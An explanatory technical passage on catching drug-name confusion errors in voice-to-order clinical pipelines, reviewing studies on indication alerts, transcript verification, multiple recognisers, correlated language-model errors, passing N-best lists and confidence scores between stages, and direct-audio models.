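Read-back needs a sender who is available and paying attention. Software can also compare an order with other evidence, such as the patient's diagnoses. This check can catch a perception error only if it uses information that the error did not affect.

Suppose again that drugs C and R sound alike and the recogniser has written "start C". Even a very capable program can't determine from those words alone which drug the doctor named. The patient's diagnoses can help, because they were on file before anyone spoke. Other words in the transcript, such as an unusual dose, can also help if the recogniser got them right and they fit only one of the drugs. The procarbazine order contained no such clue, so the pharmacist had to find one in the patient's record.

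### Asking for the missing diagnosis

Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, studied a check they had originally built to get doctors at the University of Illinois Hospital to keep each patient's list of diagnoses complete. When a prescriber ordered one of a selected group of drugs and the list contained no condition that the drug treats, the ordering software suggested one or more diagnoses. For example, an order for metformin triggered an alert if the patient had no diabetes on file. The prescriber could add a diagnosis, dismiss the alert or cancel the order.

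The team then searched nearly six years of records for wrong orders that the alerts had stopped:

1. The software issued 127,458 alerts.
2. After 2,410 of them, the prescriber never completed the order.
3. In 731 of those cases, the same prescriber ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient within five minutes.
4. In 176 of those, two clinicians who independently reviewed the chart found no plausible reason for the first drug.

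That makes 1.4 intercepted name confusions per 1,000 alerts, or one per 724.

| Drug ordered first | Drug ordered instead | Confusions intercepted | Alerts for the first drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluticasone | Fluticasone nasal | 100 | 4,565 |
| Metoprolol | Metoclopramide | 16 | 9,936 |
| Hydralazine | Diphenhydramine | 6 | 4,346 |
| Nitroprusside | Nitroglycerin | 6 | 19 |
| Propranolol | Propofol | 5 | 2,931 |
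| 34 other pairs | | 43 | |

More than half of the confusions were between the inhaled form of fluticasone, used for asthma, and the nasal spray, used for allergies. Without that pair, the rate drops to about one per 1,600 alerts. Some rarer mix-ups could have been much more dangerous, such as the one between propranolol, a heart drug, and propofol, an anaesthetic.

Only 3 of the 39 pairs were on the best-known list of confusable names at the time, and they accounted for 6 of the 176 confusions. A warning system based on that list would have missed nearly all of the confusions. The diagnosis check needs only information about what each drug is for, so it doesn't depend on a list of confusable names.

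Nobody knows what share of all name confusions the alerts caught. The study couldn't count the cases in which a prescriber dismissed the alert and ordered the wrong drug. No alert appeared if the patient had a condition that the wrong drug treats, which is common with drugs for high blood pressure. For many pairs, the check also worked in only one direction. Ordering metoprolol instead of metoclopramide could trigger an alert, but the reverse could not, because metoclopramide wasn't in the selected group.

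The study had no comparison group, so some prescribers might have noticed their mistake without any alert. It's also unclear how much the diagnosis helped. Galanter and colleagues suggest that the alert forces a brief "time out" in which the prescriber reconsiders the patient and the drug. If so, an alert that only asked "Are you sure?" might have caught some of the same errors. The difference between a pause and new information matters for AI pipelines, because a language model gains nothing from a pause unless it also gets new information or checks something it had ignored.

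A hospital that introduced these alerts only to catch wrong drugs would interrupt prescribers about 723 times for every confusion caught. In Illinois the interruptions also improved the lists of diagnoses, so catching wrong drugs required no additional interruptions. The team had chosen drugs with few uses because such alerts had performed poorly in earlier work for drugs that treat many conditions. A diagnosis also does little to reveal a mix-up when both drugs treat the same disease, as vinblastine and vincristine do in some lymphomas.

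The evidence has to stay independent of the orders it is used to check. If a prescriber ordered hydralazine by mistake and clicked on the suggested diagnosis of high blood pressure, the software added it to the record, where it could make the next wrong order look right. An ambient scribe could add a wrong diagnosis without anyone clicking on it. In the noise test by Jiang and colleagues, the sentence "I take Metformin" got into the transcript of a patient with an aching ankle. If software used that transcript to add diabetes to the patient's diagnoses, a later order for metformin would pass the check.

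### Barcodes and lists of confusable names

A pharmacy's barcode scan, like a nurse's scan at the bedside, only compares the product with the order, as Campmans, van Rhijn and colleagues (2018) explain in *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions*. If the order is wrong, the scanner will reject the right drug.

Scanning is still worth keeping. Galanter and colleagues considered it the only common measure against name confusions that has strong evidence behind it. But pharmacists surveyed by Campmans and colleagues said that the prescriber has usually made the mistake before the prescription reaches them, and they wanted alerts in the prescriber's software as well.

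The survey covered another kind of alert, which Dutch pharmacies receive when they first dispense certain drugs to a patient. A window prompts staff to check, for instance, whether the prescription is for dexamethasone or dexamphetamine, and one click closes it. The designers limited the name alerts to eight pairs of drugs so that staff wouldn't start ignoring them. Of the respondents who had noticed these alerts, 9 percent said one had prevented a mix-up in their pharmacy. That is encouraging for such a simple measure, though the figure relies on respondents' memory.

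These windows appear whether or not the drug suits the patient, so for common drugs nearly all of them are unnecessary. Only 68 percent of respondents wanted the alert for hydrochlorothiazide and hydroxyzine, compared with 97 percent for dexamethasone and dexamphetamine. Campmans and colleagues suspect that the frequent use of hydrochlorothiazide explains the difference. A check against the patient's diagnoses can cover more drugs with fewer interruptions, because it shows an alert only when the drug doesn't fit them.

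### Requiring a quote for every claim

AI developers often check a model's output by asking whether the source text supports it. Jiang and colleagues tried this on the notes from their noisiest recordings. Their remedy had three steps:

1. A language model drafted the note and attached an exact quote from the transcript to each entry that affects safety, such as an allergy.
2. The same model, in the separate role of a verifier, compared the draft with the transcript. It could delete unsupported claims but not add anything.
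3. A simple program discarded every quote that did not appear word for word in the transcript, and emptied any high-risk entry that had no valid quote left.

With background voices, the share of unsafe notes fell from 91.5 to 71.0 percent (from 249 to 193 of 272 notes). With office, cafeteria or traffic noise, it fell from 40.4 to 33.5 percent (from 110 to 91). The original instructions had already told the model to quote its sources for safety-critical claims, so the improvement probably came from enforcing that rule.

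The check removes claims that the language model invented, but it can't detect words that the recogniser invented or got wrong. "I take Metformin" passes because it is an exact quote from the transcript, although the patient never said it. A sentence also passes if the recogniser dropped the word "don't". The quote can make such an error more convincing, because a doctor who reviews the note will find a source for every claim.

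Deleting unsupported claims can also remove true ones. A real allergy disappears from the note if the recogniser garbled the words that the model needed to quote. Jiang and colleagues accepted this tradeoff deliberately. It is a fairly good one for an order, since a blank drug name at least stops the order from going through. But in a list of allergies, a reader could easily take a blank to mean that the patient has none.

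A link from each claim to the recording would be more useful than a quote from the transcript, because a clinician could hear what the patient said. Listening would take longer than reading, but it would recover information that the transcript had lost.

### Giving the scribe a camera

Some of the facts in a consultation are printed on the medicine's box. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had pharmacists act out interviews about a patient's medicines while the interviewer wore glasses that recorded video. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a structured medication history from each recording, once with the video and once from the audio alone. The test covered 100 interviews and 2,160 items of information.

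| | Video and sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| All items right | 2,114 of 2,160 | 1,750 of 2,160 |
| Drug names right | 363 of 372 | 297 of 372 |
| Strength and form right | 362 of 372 | 105 of 372 |
| Items missing | 10 | 358 |
| Items wrong | 36 | 52 |

The video produced 364 more correct items, and 348 of these came from a drop in omissions. A tablet's strength is on the label, and people often don't read it out. So the camera mainly supplied facts that nobody had said aloud. The number of wrong entries also fell, but that difference could be due to chance, so the study is only weak evidence that a camera corrects misheard words.

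The conditions may have hidden such a benefit, because the pharmacists spoke in quiet rooms, which probably left few mishearings to correct. But they also had good light, newly printed labels and mostly common medicines, all of which made the video easier to interpret. Menz and colleagues had tuned the instructions on video recordings, so the sound-only version might do better with instructions tuned on audio.

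A camera also adds perception errors. The system recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin, and a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg. But a misread label and a misheard name will rarely produce the same wrong drug, so a disagreement between the two sources is a good reason to ask. The scribe also saved images of the labels, which let a reviewer check a drug name without relying on what anyone heard.

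Checking an order against the package label works only for medicines that the patient already has and brings along, because a new prescription has no package yet. And if a pharmacy dispensed the wrong drug last month, the check will confirm the wrong drug.

Lip-reading is better evidence that a second sense can correct mishearing. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) combined Whisper with a program that reads lips from video, and added noise to the sound and defects to the picture. Whisper alone got 25.8 percent of the words wrong, and the lip-reader alone got 39.7 percent wrong. The team then calculated what the error rate would be if someone who knew the right answer picked the best words from the programs' candidate transcripts. It would be 13.7 percent with only Whisper's candidates and 4.5 percent with the lip-reader's added.

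The lip-reader was the worse of the two, but it was valuable because noise in the room doesn't affect the picture. Part of the drop comes from having more candidates to choose from, and no real system has access to the right answer. Still, a language model that received both sets of candidates cut errors by up to 57.7 percent, compared with about 10 percent for similar methods that used one set.

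### Listening again with another recogniser

Few hospitals will film their doctors for lip-reading, so a designer might run the same recording through a second speech recogniser and compare the transcripts. This adds information because the second system works from the sound rather than from the first one's text. It adds less if the two systems miss the same words.

In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran three recognisers of different designs on English audiobook recordings. The test included 380 very rare words, which occur less than about once in three million words of English. Each recogniser missed 30 to 33 percent of them. If the misses were independent, all three would have missed the same word only about 3 percent of the time (0.318 × 0.303 × 0.329), but they did so 21.6 percent of the time. So when the main recogniser missed a very rare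 word, the other two both missed it about two thirds of the time.

Some of this overlap has harmless causes, such as unusual spellings in the books. Also, recognisers that all miss a name may each write a different wrong name, and their disagreement would still be a useful warning. Borodin and colleagues did not report how often that happened. But their result suggests that a second recogniser helps least with rare words, which include most of the drug names that need checking.

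Another comparison, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), streamed the same audio to eleven recognisers. Systems with similar error rates failed in quite different ways, which makes them more useful in combination. But all eleven made some of the same errors, for example on Saudi and Emirati Arabic, so a second recogniser would protect speakers of those dialects less than its average performance suggests.

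A direct-audio model may not provide an independent check either. When Billa had Ultravox and its matching pipeline classify sentences as positive or negative, 66 percent of their shared errors involved a faulty transcript.

Even so, a model that checks a transcript should have access to the sound. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct transcripts with and without the recording. When it corrected its own transcripts from the text alone, it introduced errors into 13 to 32 percent of the ones that had been perfect. With the recording, it did this to 1 to 3 percent.

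In one case, Whisper transcribed oxiconazole, a drug for fungal infections, as "oxyconosol". Gemini changed this to OxyContin, an opioid, when it didn't have the recording, but restored the correct name when it did.

The recording didn't always help. The text-only version corrected "forxa" to the diabetes drug Forxiga, while the version with sound left the mistake. The two versions also had different instructions, so the recording may not account for the whole difference. A second model, Voxtral, rarely changed anything and did not show the same pattern.

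When Gemini corrected Whisper's transcripts of medical dictation, access to the recording raised the share of words it repaired from 2.1 to 3.3 percent. The recording reduced repairs to Gemini's own transcripts, possibly because Gemini had already used the audio once and got no new information from it. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* similarly reports that an older Gemini model made its own transcripts worse when it tried to correct them, but slightly improved those of another company's recogniser. The language models in that test were good at fixing misspelled drug names but much worse at fixing errors where one real drug had replaced another, as with metformin and warfarin.

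Designers can also give the correcting model a reference work. *MedSpeak* (2026) uses a database of how medical terms sound and how their meanings relate, and reports that the word error rate fell from 7.72 to 2.99 percent. Most of the improvement came from special training of the language model, since a trained version without the database already reached 3.58 percent. A reference work can show that R exists and sounds like C, but it has no information about which one this patient needs.

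### How often language models make the same mistakes

A language model from another company can provide a second opinion, but it may make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so agreement above 33 percent is to be expected. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a second model can't catch an error that it also makes.

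Newer models still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each miss 8 percent of wrong-drug orders and share errors to the same degree. About 4.9 percent of those orders would then get past both models, compared with 0.64 percent if the errors were independent.

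A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of models and ρ the average correlation between their errors. For the three models, ρ was 0.56, which gives 3 / 2.12 ≈ 1.4 votes. Adding more models of the same kind would never bring the total above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. (The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.)

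Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would almost always have been right. The test deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so unanimous models may be more reliable on clearer questions. But human annotators' votes on the same material were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the result.

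A weaker model can be a more independent check. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so a hospital that used one to check orders would get many false alarms. On one of the two datasets, majority voting also worked better with just the three strongest models than with the mixed group.

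In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which of 38 models fail together by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two models write in similar patterns, a compression program needs less space for their answers together. Pairs with the least similar patterns shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The link was fairly weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. For a hospital choosing between models, testing them on its own known mix-ups would be more direct.

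In all these experiments, the models received correct questions, so the overlap could be even larger when they read the same wrong transcript. For a spoken order, giving one checking model the patient's diagnoses and current medicines is therefore probably more useful than adding several models that read only the transcript.

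## Passing on alternatives and confidence with the transcript

When it is uncertain which drug a doctor named, the recogniser often still has the other candidates and an estimate of how likely each one is. Designers can pass this information on with the transcript in several forms, which differ in the resources they require and in how useful they are to the next stage.

Suppose a doctor orders hydroxyzine by voice on a bad line. The recogniser gives "start hydroxyzine 50 mg" a probability of 55 percent, "start hydralazine 50 mg" 30 percent, and "start hydroxyzine 15 mg" 15 percent. The next stage could receive any of the following:

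| Form | What the next stage receives |
|---|---|
| Single-best output | start hydroxyzine 50 mg |
| Word scores | start (1.00) hydroxyzine (0.70) 50 (0.85) mg (1.00) |
| N-best list | start hydroxyzine 50 mg (0.55); start hydralazine 50 mg (0.30); start hydroxyzine 15 mg (0.15) |
| Confusion network | start (1.00); hydroxyzine (0.70) or hydralazine (0.30); 50 (0.85) or 15 (0.15); mg (1.00) |
| 20 random samples | start hydroxyzine 50 mg (11 times); start hydralazine 50 mg (6 times); start hydroxyzine 15 mg (3 times) |

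### Word scores and N-best lists

Word scores are the easiest form to pass on, since they add only one number per word and many recognisers already produce them. The next stage can use them to decide which words to question. But a score of 0.70 for hydroxyzine doesn't show that the other candidate is hydralazine, so a language model has to guess that name before it can check whether the patient has high blood pressure. Words that the recogniser dropped have no score.

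Labels can also give the reason a word is doubtful. Peng and colleagues, whose programs separate noisy words from unfamiliar ones, write the cause into the transcript around each doubtful word. In one of their examples, the speaker said "relative to peers" and the recogniser wrote "vours", which the program correctly labelled as noisy. The program also labelled "about" as noisy, although the recogniser had got that word right.

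An N-best list gives the next stage the competing transcripts. That stage can then combine each transcript's score with its own evidence, as in the earlier example where a patient's record raised the probability of drug R from 10 to 84 percent. The list makes the language model's input longer, and *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) points out that getting it from the recogniser may cost extra in practice.

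A list is only useful if it contains the right words. Researchers check this with an "oracle", which *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) defines as choosing, for each recording, the listed candidate closest to the true transcript. No real system can do this, but the resulting error rate shows how good the list is. The list's contents limit N-best rescoring, which *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) describes as a common method. The recogniser produces a fixed list, a language model scores each candidate, and the system picks the one with the best combined score, so it can't recover a drug name that is missing from the list.

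Long recordings are a particular problem for lists of alternative transcripts. If a dictated note has ten doubtful words with two options each, there are 1,024 possible transcripts. A list of five covers very few of these, and all five might contain the same wrong drug name and differ only in words like "the" and "a".

### Lattices and confusion networks

A lattice is a graph that stores many transcripts compactly. Each link carries a word and a cost, and each path from start to end is one possible transcript. The path with the lowest total cost is the single-best output, and the N paths with the lowest total costs make up the N-best list, as *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes.

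A confusion network simplifies the lattice into a row of slots. Each slot holds the competing words for one position, with probabilities that add to 1. Ten doubtful words with two options each take 20 entries. According to *Joint Contextual Modeling for ASR Correction and Language Understanding* (2020), confusion networks are much smaller than lattices but about as accurate or better. That study built its confusion networks from N-best lists by aligning the candidates word by word.

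The simplification loses information about which words occurred together. In the example above, the network gives "start hydralazine 15 mg" a probability of 0.30 × 0.15, or 4.5 percent, although the recogniser never output that combination. This matters for a drug order because whether a dose makes sense depends on the drug. A lattice or an N-best list keeps the drug and dose together.

Language models learn mainly from ordinary text, so designers have to write the graph out as text before a model can use it. *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (2024) put confusion networks into the prompt this way. Some current recognisers also don't produce lattices. Whisper's choice of each token, for example, depends on all the earlier ones, so its search yields separate candidates rather than paths that split and rejoin.

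### Running samples through the whole pipeline

Every form so far describes doubt about the words. Sampling can show what that doubt does to the final action. An early statement of the idea is *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (2006), by Finkel, Manning and Ng, who worked on chains of programs that analyse written text. Applied to speech, their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw one transcript at random from the recogniser, so that each possible transcript comes up as often as its probability implies.
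2. Give it to the next stage and draw one of that stage's possible outputs in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the pipeline.
4. Repeat many times and choose the final output that came up most often.

Finkel, Manning and Ng reported useful gains over passing on one answer at each stage. The method is easy to add to an existing system because each stage still receives a single ordinary input. Counting the results approximates the sum over all possible transcripts without listing them.

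For a safety check, the counts for each order are more useful than the most frequent order alone. If 6 of 20 runs end in an order for hydralazine, there is good reason not to treat hydroxyzine as settled. Keeping only the most frequent order would discard that uncertainty again at the last step.

Plain sampling also doesn't let later evidence change how often each transcript comes up. Suppose the patient's record favours hydralazine by 50 to 1. Hydroxyzine still appears in 14 of the 20 transcripts, and a language model that treats its input as correct will order it 14 times. To account for the record, the system has to weight each run by how well its drug fits the patient. Hydralazine's 6 runs then have a combined weight of 6 × 50 = 300, against 14 for hydroxyzine, which gives hydralazine about 96 percent of the total.

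The number of language model runs needed depends on the number of different transcripts. Here there are only three, so a model that always gives the same output for the same input needs three runs instead of 20. But small samples easily miss unlikely alternatives. Twenty samples miss a candidate with a probability of 10 percent about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), and one with a probability of 1 percent about 82 percent of the time.

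*Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) uses a related method inside a recogniser. One model proposes the K most likely sequences of speech sounds, and a language model turns each of them into possible sentences. The system then adds up the support for each sentence:

score(sentence) = sum over k of P(sounds k | audio) × P(sentence | sounds k)

The system can choose a sentence because several slightly different sound sequences support it, even if none of them was the most likely. But it still outputs a single transcript, so later stages don't receive the alternatives.

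### Why recognisers' raw scores mislead

All these calculations assume that the probabilities are roughly right. A recogniser's raw confidence in a token is usually the token's softmax probability. Softmax converts the scores of all possible tokens into positive numbers that add up to 1. This confidence tends to be too high, as Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*.

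Splitting words into pieces can add to the problem. Suppose a recogniser writes "hydroxyzine" in three pieces with probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.99. The last piece is nearly certain because hardly anything else could follow the first two, whatever the doctor said. The average, 0.84, obscures the low probability of the second piece, which is the one that distinguishes this drug from hydralazine, while the minimum, 0.55, preserves it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the minimum worked best for raw probabilities, but other researchers use the average.

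Raw scores can also be too low. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, trace this to beam search, which picks the transcript with the best total score, even though some of its tokens may not have ranked first at their own steps. A token ranked second has a probability of at most 0.5, because the token above it has at least as much. In general, a token ranked r can't exceed 1/r, even if the whole sentence makes it clear that the token is right.

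To measure calibration, researchers sort words into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its words that are right. Two summaries are common:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size.
- **Maximum calibration error (MCE)** is the gap in the worst group.

Suppose a recogniser gives 980 of 1,000 words an average score of 0.99, and 99 percent of them are right. It gives the other 20 an average of 0.70, but only half are right. The ECE is 0.4 percentage points, which looks excellent, while the MCE is 20 points. If the drug names are among those 20 words, the MCE is the better warning.

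Jia and Van hamme trained a very small network to produce better scores from information that beam search already computes. For each word, it uses the word's score and rank, the total scores of everything before and after it, and its number of tokens. The network has about 400 parameters and adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per recording. They tested it on a recogniser trained on audiobooks:

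| Test recordings | ECE, raw | ECE, new | MCE, raw | MCE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 1.67% | 0.35% | 17.91% | 8.17% |
| Unfamiliar recordings by volunteers | 23.84% | 18.62% | 47.21% | 32.78% |
| The same, after training the network on similar recordings | 23.84% | 2.27% | 47.21% | 12.15% |

The improvement on clean speech is large, but the method largely fails on unfamiliar recordings, where the worst group is still off by almost 33 points. By one standard measure, the scores there were less informative than giving every word the same score. These recordings were a severe test, since the recogniser got 45.8 percent of the words wrong. But the last row suggests that a hospital could fix much of the problem with 20,000 correctly transcribed recordings of its own staff, without changing the recogniser.

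Improving calibration didn't always improve ranking. On clean speech, the chance that a random correct word scored higher than a random wrong one fell from 93 to 90 percent, so the new scores are better for calculating probabilities but slightly worse for choosing which words to check first. In the last test in the table, the ranking improved too, from 79 to 89 percent.

The method also considers only the winning transcript. Jia and Van hamme acknowledge that it can't detect when several complete transcripts have nearly equal scores, as with hydroxyzine and hydralazine. They excluded dropped words from the test and didn't measure calibration on drug names.

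Aggarwal and colleagues, at the software company Sprinklr, used a method that takes more computation. They retrained copies of Whisper to score each word of a finished transcript against the recording. On nine collections of recordings, the raw probabilities ranked a correct word above a wrong one 69 to 86 percent of the time. The large version of the new scorer did so 77 to 94 percent of the time and did better than the raw probabilities on every collection, although its training data came from only one of them.

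It also worked on transcripts from another company's recogniser, where it raised the figure from 86 to 94 percent. This helps hospitals whose supplier provides poor scores or none. The drawback is that a second large model has to process every recording.

### Do language models use the alternatives?

Most experiments ask a language model to read the alternatives and write a better transcript. The results are mixed:

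- *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews two competitions in transcribing conversations recorded from across a room. One of the best teams used a language model to rescore its candidates and gained little, probably because its recogniser already contained three smaller language models. The review calls the benefit "debatable" for strong recognisers.
- A survey, *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), describes a more successful method. It led a model through questions about the task and an example before showing it the candidates, and the corrected transcripts had fewer errors than the best choices from the list.

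To improve on the listed candidates, a model has to write words that none of them contain. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), for example, models received five candidates for each sentence in West Frisian, a language of the northern Netherlands, but were free to write something else. This freedom helps if the right drug is missing from the list, but it also lets the model introduce a drug that nobody mentioned. The survey describes a safer variant in which software replaces the model's answer with the closest candidate from the list.

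Word-level confidence scores seem to help models decide what to correct. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) gave a language model transcripts of people with speech disorders, along with the recogniser's confidence. The model tried to correct low-confidence sentences more often than high-confidence ones. In high-confidence sentences from three test sets, its changes made the transcript worse only 1.1 to 5.0 percent of the time.

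One transcript read "cub bear teased his papa". Without confidence scores, the model changed "teased" to "asked", which is more common but wrong. With scores, it left the word alone because the recogniser had been confident about it. In another sentence, it still corrected "trained at" to "trading at". Because the model relies on the scores, it will be more likely to leave a wrong drug name in place if the recogniser is confident about it.

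### Correcting the transcript or acting on several

A correction stage produces a new single-best output. In the hydroxyzine example, it can usually do no better than pick the candidate with a probability of 55 percent. The ordering stage then receives one sentence with no indication of the 45 percent chance that it is wrong, which is another case of confidence laundering.

A pipeline can instead keep the candidates and work out the action for each one:

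| Transcript | Tool call | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| start hydroxyzine 50 mg | `place_order(drug="hydroxyzine", dose_mg=50)` | 0.55 |
| start hydralazine 50 mg | `place_order(drug="hydralazine", dose_mg=50)` | 0.30 |
| start hydroxyzine 15 mg | `place_order(drug="hydroxyzine", dose_mg=15)` | 0.15 |

The three calls differ in the drug and the dose, so those are the details in doubt. If the candidates had been "set the temperature to 22" and "set a temperature to 22", both would have led to the same call, and the system could have ignored the difference. Comparing calls separates the recognition errors that change the action from the many that don't, which word scores alone can't do.

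In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty* (2023), researchers at Apple gave a language model the N-best list and had it do the task directly rather than produce a better transcript. The tasks were deciding whether someone was talking to the device and detecting keywords. On both, systems with the list did better than systems with only the top candidate. The researchers explained N-best lists to the model in the prompt and also trained it on the tasks.

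*Device-Directed Speech Detection*, the 2024 study mentioned above, also included a cost after each candidate. Together with the speaker's previous request, the alternatives improved detection by roughly 20 to 40 percent, but that figure doesn't show how much came from the alternatives alone. The trained systems also did much better than a model that was only prompted with instructions, so an off-the-shelf model may not make good use of a list of alternatives.

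In these studies the answer was one of a few categories or keywords, which is much simpler than a tool call with several arguments. There seems to be no published test of an agent given scored alternatives for a spoken drug order. The models in the 2023 and 2024 studies are also old, and current ones probably understand lists of alternatives better without special training.

### Warning the model that the transcript may be wrong

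A warning is the easiest way to convey uncertainty, since it requires no extra information from the recogniser. In Jung and Choi's Korean test, a warning that also asked the models to infer what the speaker meant did not reliably help. The table shows the models' average scores across seven noise levels, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

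| Language model | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE, 32 billion parameters | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| SOLAR, 10.7 billion | 60.6 | 56.9 |

The largest gain was half a point, and SOLAR lost almost four points. One example question asked for the calendar of the Qing dynasty, and the recogniser transcribed "Qing" as "first". A model could have spotted this error from the accompanying passage, which was about the Qing calendar, but it was given the same passage when there was no warning.

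A more specific warning might work better. *Ask, Don't Guess* puts brackets and question marks around the doubtful part of the transcript, so the order would read `start [?hydroxyzine?] 50 mg`. The system asks the speaker about that part, then gives the language model the marked transcript, the question and the answer. Unlike a general warning, this gives the model new evidence and shows where it applies.

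### Models that listen directly

A direct-audio model needs none of these formats, because it receives the sound itself. Jung and Choi compared one such model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which contains a 7-billion-parameter language model, with a pipeline that combined Whisper with nearly the same language model. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 5.8 points higher on average over the seven noise levels. The gap was 3.7 points on clean speech and 11.2 points in the worst noise.

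About three points of the direct-audio model's lead probably come from differences between the language models rather than better speech perception. On clean speech, the direct-audio model scored 85.0, while the pipeline's language model scored 81.9 when given the exact written question. But noise also hurt the direct-audio model less. In the worst noise, it kept 74 percent of its clean score, compared with 64 percent for the pipeline. The test used one direct-audio model and one synthetic voice.

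*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, the 2026 study in which "Heat down" became "Feet down", made a similar comparison for commands. It trained both kinds of system on the same written examples and tested them on speech mixed with other voices. In the noisy condition, the other voices were as loud as the speaker. These are the results for the larger models, in percent.

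| Task | Direct audio, clean | Pipeline, clean | Direct audio, noisy | Pipeline, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete function call for a smart home | 90.2 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 44.8 |
| Type of request | 86.0 | 82.0 | 33.3 | 26.1 |
| Details such as names and dates | 65.1 | 59.8 | 22.4 | 20.7 |

In one case, a speaker said "Turn off the screen brightness" and Whisper transcribed this as "turn off this room privately". The pipeline then switched off a privacy mode, a valid command that the speaker had not given. The direct-audio model correctly set the brightness to zero.

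The advantage was smaller for details, and with the smaller models it disappeared in heavy noise (20.2 against 20.4 percent). This is a serious limitation for drug orders, where the details matter most. Even the better system got nearly half the function calls wrong in the loudest noise, so systems that avoid the transcript still need to detect uncertainty.

Jung and Choi also worked on this study, and both tests used the same family of models, so neither test independently confirms the other. Billa found the opposite with other direct-audio models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was 2 points better than the best pipeline at judging whether sentences were positive or negative in clean audio, but 5.6 points worse in loud babble. Whether a direct-audio model handles noise better than a pipeline apparently depends more on the model than on the general design.

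Direct-audio models did less well at tool calls on two other benchmarks. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) found that pipelines consistently did better, especially at filling in the arguments. In *Spoken Function Calling* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-4o-Audio fell from 80 percent on the simplest requests to 30 percent on the hardest, which required the model to notice missing details or combine information from several turns. Newer models would probably do better on both.

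### Does a direct-audio model keep the doubt?

A model that works directly from audio has all the evidence the sound contains about what the speaker said, and it can in principle keep both hydroxyzine and hydralazine as candidates until it has to act. Removing the transcript removes one handoff, but the model's tool call still has only one value in the drug field, so the ordering system receives no more information than before.

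*Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (Javadi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether audio language models can report their own uncertainty. The researchers added noise to recordings, had the direct-audio model Qwen2-Audio transcribe them, and separately asked it whether its transcription would be free of errors. It usually answered yes, even for recordings it transcribed badly. Showing it one good and one bad example first helped only a little.

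The information was nevertheless present inside the model. Javadi and colleagues trained a small program to sort recordings into four classes, from no errors to more than 30 percent of words wrong, using the output of the model's audio encoder, the part that converts sound into internal data for the language model. On unfamiliar voices and noises, the program chose the right class 80 percent of the time. Predictions based on the probabilities of the model's own output tokens were right 68 percent of the time, and even predictions based on the exact noise level were right only 61 percent of the time.

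The program needs almost no compute and runs before the model transcribes anything, so it could trigger a request to repeat. But it rates whole recordings rather than words. One wrong drug name in a 20-word order is an error rate of 5 percent, which falls into the second-best class. The team also excluded recordings that the model transcribed poorly even without noise, so the test doesn't show whether the program can detect a rare drug name that the model gets wrong even in clear audio.

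*Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) supports the idea that the sound does affect these models' uncertainty. It compared many ways of measuring uncertainty when models answer questions about recordings. Removing the audio made these measures much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while removing the question did far less damage. A developer who can't look inside a model can use one of the simpler methods, which is to run the same recording several times and check whether the tool calls agree. Agreement doesn't prove the calls are right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

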